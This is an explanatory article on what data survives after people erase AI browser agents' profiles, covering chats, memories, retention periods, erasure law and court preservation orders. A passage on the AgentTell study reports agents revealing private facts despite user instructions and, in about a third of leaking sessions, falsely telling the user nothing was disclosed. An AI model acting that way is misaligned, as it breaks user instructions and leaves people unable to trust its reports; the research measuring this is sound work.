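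In July, OpenAI told users that the new cloud browser could not use saved cookies to sign in to websites at launch, so the agent's logins probably didn't carry over. This doesn't show what happened to the old cookies.

None of the companies said in these notices that they had deleted users' saved profiles, but that isn't evidence that they kept them. A provider that shuts down a remote browser has little use for the profiles and may well erase them. Former users of the two remote tools can best protect their accounts by signing in to each website and ending all other sessions. That would make any remaining login cookie useless, though it wouldn't erase the cookie or any tracking identifiers stored with it.

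### Keeping less in the first place

People whose agent works in their own browser can create a temporary profile for a sensitive task and delete it afterwards. Deleting the whole profile removes every store at once, so they don't have to work out which category covers which store. W3C notes that private browsing modes keep data off the disk more reliably than clearing it later does, since most browsers make only a "best effort" to remove every trace.

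For ChatGPT's cloud browser and Spark's remote browser, the nearest equivalent is to clear the saved data after each sensitive task, as Google recommends for Spark. The user has to log in again next time.

Logging out after a task is a compromise for accounts the agent rarely needs. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, users can ask for a link to take control and then sign out of the website themselves. They could also ask the agent to log out as its last step, though it's sensible to check that it did. A cookie from the site may remain in the browser, but a later task that goes wrong can't open the account without a new login.

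A blocked website can't store anything through a direct visit. Users can block individual websites in OpenAI's cloud browser under Settings > Cloud browser, and these choices override the general setting. With the "Always allow" setting, which OpenAI doesn't recommend, users don't get a chance to refuse a new website. In the desktop tools, website permissions are under Settings > Browser for the built-in browser and Settings > Computer use for Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

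Withdrawing a website's permission and deleting its data are different actions, and OpenAI describes the two controls separately. A shop that the user blocks today may already have a cookie from last month, so the user should also clear the shop's data in case they ever allow it again.

Blocking the shop also doesn't block an advertising company that appears on other websites. For an agent that works in the user's own Chrome, the most useful setting is blocking third-party cookies, under Settings > Privacy and security > Third-party cookies. Some embedded logins may then fail. Chrome lets the user make a temporary exception for the website they are on, but according to Google, it lasts 90 days in an ordinary window unless the user turns it off sooner. An exception made to finish one purchase could still apply to an agent's tasks almost three months later.

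OpenAI also advises people to use a connected app when it can do the job directly. A task done that way leaves no website cookies in the cloud browser to delete.

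## What remains after the profile is erased

Suppose a user has an agent book a clinic appointment, then erases the agent's whole browser profile. This deletes the clinic's cookie, the saved copy of its logo and the visited link. The chat in which the user asked for the appointment remains, as do the clinic's record of the booking and anything the AI tool saved to its memory about it. The browser's deletion menu can't erase these records because they are on the provider's and the clinic's computers.

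### Chats and screenshots

The chat is often the most revealing record, because it may give the reason for the appointment as well as the time and place. A deleted ChatGPT chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI can keep the chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already been separated from the user's account. An archived chat stays until the user deletes it.

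With the retired ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could take longer, up to 90 days, to remove a deleted chat and its screenshots, which could show the clinic's pages. OpenAI gives no separate limit for the cloud browser that replaced the agent, but it says that information from websites follows the user's ChatGPT data controls, so the 30-day rule probably applies.

OpenAI says it does not store a separate, complete record of what the extension does when ChatGPT works in the user's own Chrome. It stores only what becomes part of the task, such as text the model reads, screenshots and summaries. If the task is booking a clinic appointment, this could include all the sensitive information involved.

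Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but users can change this to three months, 36 months or never. If they turn off the Keep Activity setting, Google saves new chats for only 72 hours. Gemini Spark works only with Keep Activity on, so the 72-hour limit is not available for bookings made with Spark. Spark can also save files about its tasks on a remote computer, including sensitive details from the user's connected apps. Deleting the chat does not delete those files or the remote browser's cookies.

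### What the tool remembers

Some tools also keep a browser memory, a summary of the user's browsing that the model can use later. OpenAI's former Atlas browser offered this as an option. OpenAI's servers summarised the pages a user visited and deleted the page contents straight afterwards. The company used the summaries to update a list of memories and deleted the summaries within seven days. OpenAI published no time limit for the memories. Deleting the browsing history in Atlas also deleted the memories based on it, but deleting ChatGPT chats did not.

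OpenAI designed filters to keep medical records and other private data out of the summaries, but they did not catch everything. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* reports that Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, found that Atlas had saved information about sexual and reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor. One person's test can't show how often this happened. A clinic booking contains the same kind of information.

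The closest current equivalent is ChatGPT's general memory, which draws on chats, files and connected apps. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* reports that the ChatGPT desktop app can also refer to recently visited pages if the user has turned on browser history.

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. If it has saved a note that the user has a knee injury, deleting the clinic chat does not necessarily delete the note. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both, and adds that the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Two of the controls are easy to misread:

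- "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but does not delete the original information.
- Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on.

### Copies that the user can't delete

Human reviewers read some Gemini chats to help improve Google's services. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, then keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. A disconnected chat isn't necessarily anonymous, because its text may contain a name, such as a patient's.

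OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read chats for specific purposes, such as investigating abuse or improving its models. It says users can opt out of having their chats used to improve models. It does not state a limit on how long it keeps chats that it has separated from an account.

Both companies may also train models on consumers' chats, depending on the user's settings. Turning training off excludes new chats, and deleting an old chat may keep it out of future training. Neither step undoes past training, because a model does not store each chat as a separate file that someone can remove.

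The clinic also has a record of who is coming and when, and its web server may have logged the agent's visit. Cancelling the appointment usually changes the appointment record rather than erasing it. If the patient attends, the law may require the clinic to keep the treatment record for years. In Germany, the usual period is ten years after treatment ends.

The table follows the booking through these records. The dates show when the rule was current.

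| Record | Who holds it | What deletes it | How long that takes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat | OpenAI | The user deletes the chat | Up to 30 days, with security and legal exceptions | October 2026 |
| Pages the cloud browser has read | OpenAI | Probably deleting the chat | Probably up to 30 days | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent's chats and screenshots | OpenAI | The user deletes the chat | Up to 90 days | Retired product; August 2026 |
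| Saved ChatGPT memory | OpenAI | The user deletes the memory and its source | Logs may remain for up to 30 days | October 2026 |
| Atlas's page summaries | OpenAI | Automatic deletion | Up to 7 days | Retired product; June 2026 |
| Atlas's browser memories | OpenAI | Deleting the browsing history in Atlas | No limit given | Retired product; June 2026 |
| Gemini chat | Google | The user, or automatic deletion | 18 months by default if automatic | August 2026 |
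| Reviewed copy of a Gemini chat | Google | Google, at the end of the period | Up to three years | August 2026 |
| Log of how often someone uses Gemini | Google | Deleting the Google Account | No limit before then | June 2026 |
| What a model learned from the chat | OpenAI or Google | No user control | No limit given | Not applicable |
| Appointment and patient account | The clinic | The clinic, when the law allows | Often several years | Varies by country |

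### Whether browser assistants profile their users

These are the companies' own descriptions. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested what assistants actually collected and remembered in *Big Help or Big Brother?*. The assistants were Chrome extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them. Most came from small companies, and the one called Copilot is not Microsoft's. An early version of the paper covered ten assistants, while the final one, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, covers nine.

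The researchers invented a rich man, born in the 1980s, who lived in Southern California and loved horses. They revealed these five facts to each assistant in one of three ways: through searches and direct questions, by visiting ten relevant web pages, or by having the assistant summarise those pages. They then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user was rich, and asked for three holiday activities. A suggestion involving horses counted as personalisation. In a control test, they asked the same questions without revealing anything first. They ran each test three times and used the majority answer.

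After the searches and direct questions, Monica, Sider, Copilot and ChatGPT for Google showed that they had learned all five facts and used them to personalise their suggestions, even in a new browser tab. HARPA used what it had learned only in the original tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no clear signs of profiling, and Merlin and MaxAI gave inconsistent results.

The evidence that assistants learn from ordinary browsing is much weaker. Monica and Sider correctly answered the questions about age and interests after the ten page visits, but they had given the same answers in the control test. Copilot learned nothing from the visits alone, but it picked up the user's location and interests when it summarised the pages.

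The study also does not directly show that assistants remember people from one session to the next, because it tested memory only in a new tab within the same browser session. The best evidence of longer memory is the data the extensions stored. HARPA and Copilot kept the user's entire chat history in IndexedDB and sent it to their servers with each new question, so both could probably recall a conversation from the week before. Chrome's ordinary deletion menu probably leaves this history in place because it belongs to the extension rather than to a website.

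In a separate set of 200 tests, the researchers used each of the ten assistants on 20 websites, half of which required a login. Several assistants sent medical details from a university's patient portal to their makers' servers. Merlin collected a social security number typed into a tax form. It also sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a measurement service, so deleting a chat from Merlin might not remove every copy.

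Perplexity's extension avoided the problem by sending only the page's address. The company's server then opened the page without the user's login, so it received only what the public could see. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), a summary from UC Davis, the researchers' university, quotes Vekaria calling the extension the most private assistant in the study.

That finding does not extend to Perplexity's later browser, Comet. In *Perplexity Comet leaks your entire browsing history to their servers*, Kaul reports that Comet sent Perplexity the address of a page he opened, although he had turned off the assistant and every privacy option he could find. He saw the same behaviour on 27 June 2026. Kaul appears to have ties to Brave, a competitor, and he demonstrates the problem with only one website and doesn't show whether Perplexity keeps the addresses. Still, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that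 Comet could recall facts from earlier conversations, so it has a longer memory than the old extension.

Memory use has also become more visible since the study. ChatGPT now sometimes lists the past chats or saved memories it used for an answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. No one appears to have repeated the full study with current versions of the assistants.

### Recognising a user without stored data

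Even if no identifier remains in the browser, a website may be able to connect a new visit with an old one.

An account is the most reliable way to link visits made before and after the profile is erased, just as it is for visits from separate profiles. When the agent next signs in, the clinic can attach the new cookie to the old record.

Clearing a profile does not change the network address, which a website needs to send pages back. This address identifies a user less precisely. A home connection may keep the same address for weeks, but everyone in the household usually shares it. A remote browser normally connects from a data centre, so its address may identify the provider but not the customer.

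A website can also read a browser fingerprint, a combination of characteristics such as screen size, time zone, fonts and graphics hardware that may be rare even when each one is common. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that about 84% of some 470,000 browsers had a unique fingerprint, though the people who visited its test site were probably more technical than most. A 2018 study of about two million fingerprints from a French website found that only a third were unique. Fingerprints also change when people update their software. If a provider runs thousands of identical remote browsers, a fingerprint may reveal which AI tool is visiting but not which user it is working for.

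An agent's memory can affect what it does in a browser with no saved data. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a person's location or diet, to write better search queries. If the agent remembers the clinic visit, it might search on Friday for running shoes for an injured knee. The shoe shop could then learn about the injury without a cookie. Similar searches every few months might also help a website guess that they came from the same person.

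### What an agent's choices reveal

Two studies from late 2026 measured how much private information an agent's choices reveal. Neither depends on cookies or other stored browser data.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in 9,760 sessions. It gave agents a private fact on one website and then a task on another. The user had told the agents not to reveal personal details, and the second task didn't require them to. In 61.1% of the sessions in which an agent knew a private fact, it still chose an option that matched the fact.

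Instructions did not prevent leaks. In some sessions, the agent wrote itself a note not to share the information, but in 56.7% of those sessions its choice still revealed it. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent wrongly told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

This leak happened within one session, because both tasks took place in the same conversation and the agents had no memory of earlier conversations. Starting a new conversation between the clinic booking and the shopping would remove this risk, unless the tool had saved the information to longer-term memory.

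Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*. They tried to reconstruct facts about 26 fictional users from the choices agents made over 378 turns, and their average F1 score was 0.80. F1 combines the proportion of guesses that are right with the proportion of true facts found, and a perfect score is 1. Four existing defences made almost no difference to the score. The researchers' own defence, which makes the pages an agent requests depend less on the user's private information, cut it to 0.39.

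The score measures how much the choices revealed about a person, not whether a website could recognise that person in a later session. A website could plausibly link separate sessions through behaviour alone, especially if the agent has a long memory, but neither study demonstrates this.

### Legal rights to erasure

Where the user can't delete a record, the law may require the company to do it. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people in the EU can have a company erase their personal data if, for example, the company no longer needs it, they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or they object to its use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. It must also tell others who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

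The legal basis for using the data affects how easily a user can have it erased. Google says it relies on consent for Gemini's memory feature, so a user can withdraw consent and ask Google to erase the memories. It relies mainly on its "legitimate interests" for improving its products, so a user who wants a reviewed chat erased would probably have to object, and Google could argue that its reasons for keeping the chat are stronger.

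Google might also say that it can no longer tell whose chat it is. The GDPR generally excuses a company from erasing data if it can show that it can't identify the person, unless the person supplies information that identifies them. Advertising companies could say the same about a cookie identifier that the user has already deleted. Someone who plans to request erasure may therefore want to do so before clearing the profile.

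The right to erasure has exceptions for legal duties, public health, research, freedom of expression and legal claims. A clinic can refuse to erase a treatment record that the law requires it to keep, but it would find it harder to justify keeping a marketing profile based on the patient's visits to its website.

California's main privacy law gives residents a similar right against larger businesses and some smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend the deadline once by another 45. It must also pass the request to its service providers. The right covers information collected from the person and has many exceptions, including security, legal duties and some internal uses that the customer would expect. It excludes medical records covered by health privacy laws, so it would rarely help with the clinic's own files.

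Users often don't know which advertising companies hold their data. California has tried to solve part of this problem with a website where residents can send one deletion request to all registered data brokers (companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with). Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026.

Neither EU nor California law has fully settled what erasure means for a trained model. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Since 2025, California law has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system that is able to output it. An erasure request could therefore apply to a model in principle, but removing one person's data from it may be technically difficult.

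### When a court suspends deletion

A court can also order a company to keep data that its users have deleted. A court ordered OpenAI to do this in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, who wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally delete. The order covered temporary chats and answers from OpenAI's developer API, according to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. Most other users could still delete a chat from their screen, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

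OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides. The company still had to keep what it had already preserved, along with new logs from certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom was exempt. In October 2025, OpenAI said in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it was storing some data from April to September separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

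If someone in the United States booked a clinic appointment with ChatGPT agent in August 2025 and deleted the chat the same day, that store could therefore still hold a copy of the chat. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the preserved data includes the agent's screenshots.

In November 2025, the court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised chat logs. *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the judge found that it had not explained the risk to users when a protective order already restricted how the publishers could use the logs. In March 2026, she ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases, quotes the order as requiring the two sides to first agree on how to remove identifying details.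 These logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, so they are not just the chats saved under the 2025 order.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). On 2 November the case was still awaiting a ruling on whether the judge could decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has deleted the preserved chats.

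Companies that use AI agents may now have another reason to keep records. A US Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 tells federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo creates no new legal duty to keep records. But the memo specifically mentions arrangements in which a model's provider stores no prompts or answers, so a cautious company might keep more than it otherwise would.

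Stored chats can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI, a chatbot company in bankruptcy, wants to sell its platform and nearly all its private consumer data, including chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts. An anonymous bidder has offered $10 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, and 42 state attorneys general have objected to this one. A browser agent's provider could also face pressure to sell its users' chats if it went bankrupt.
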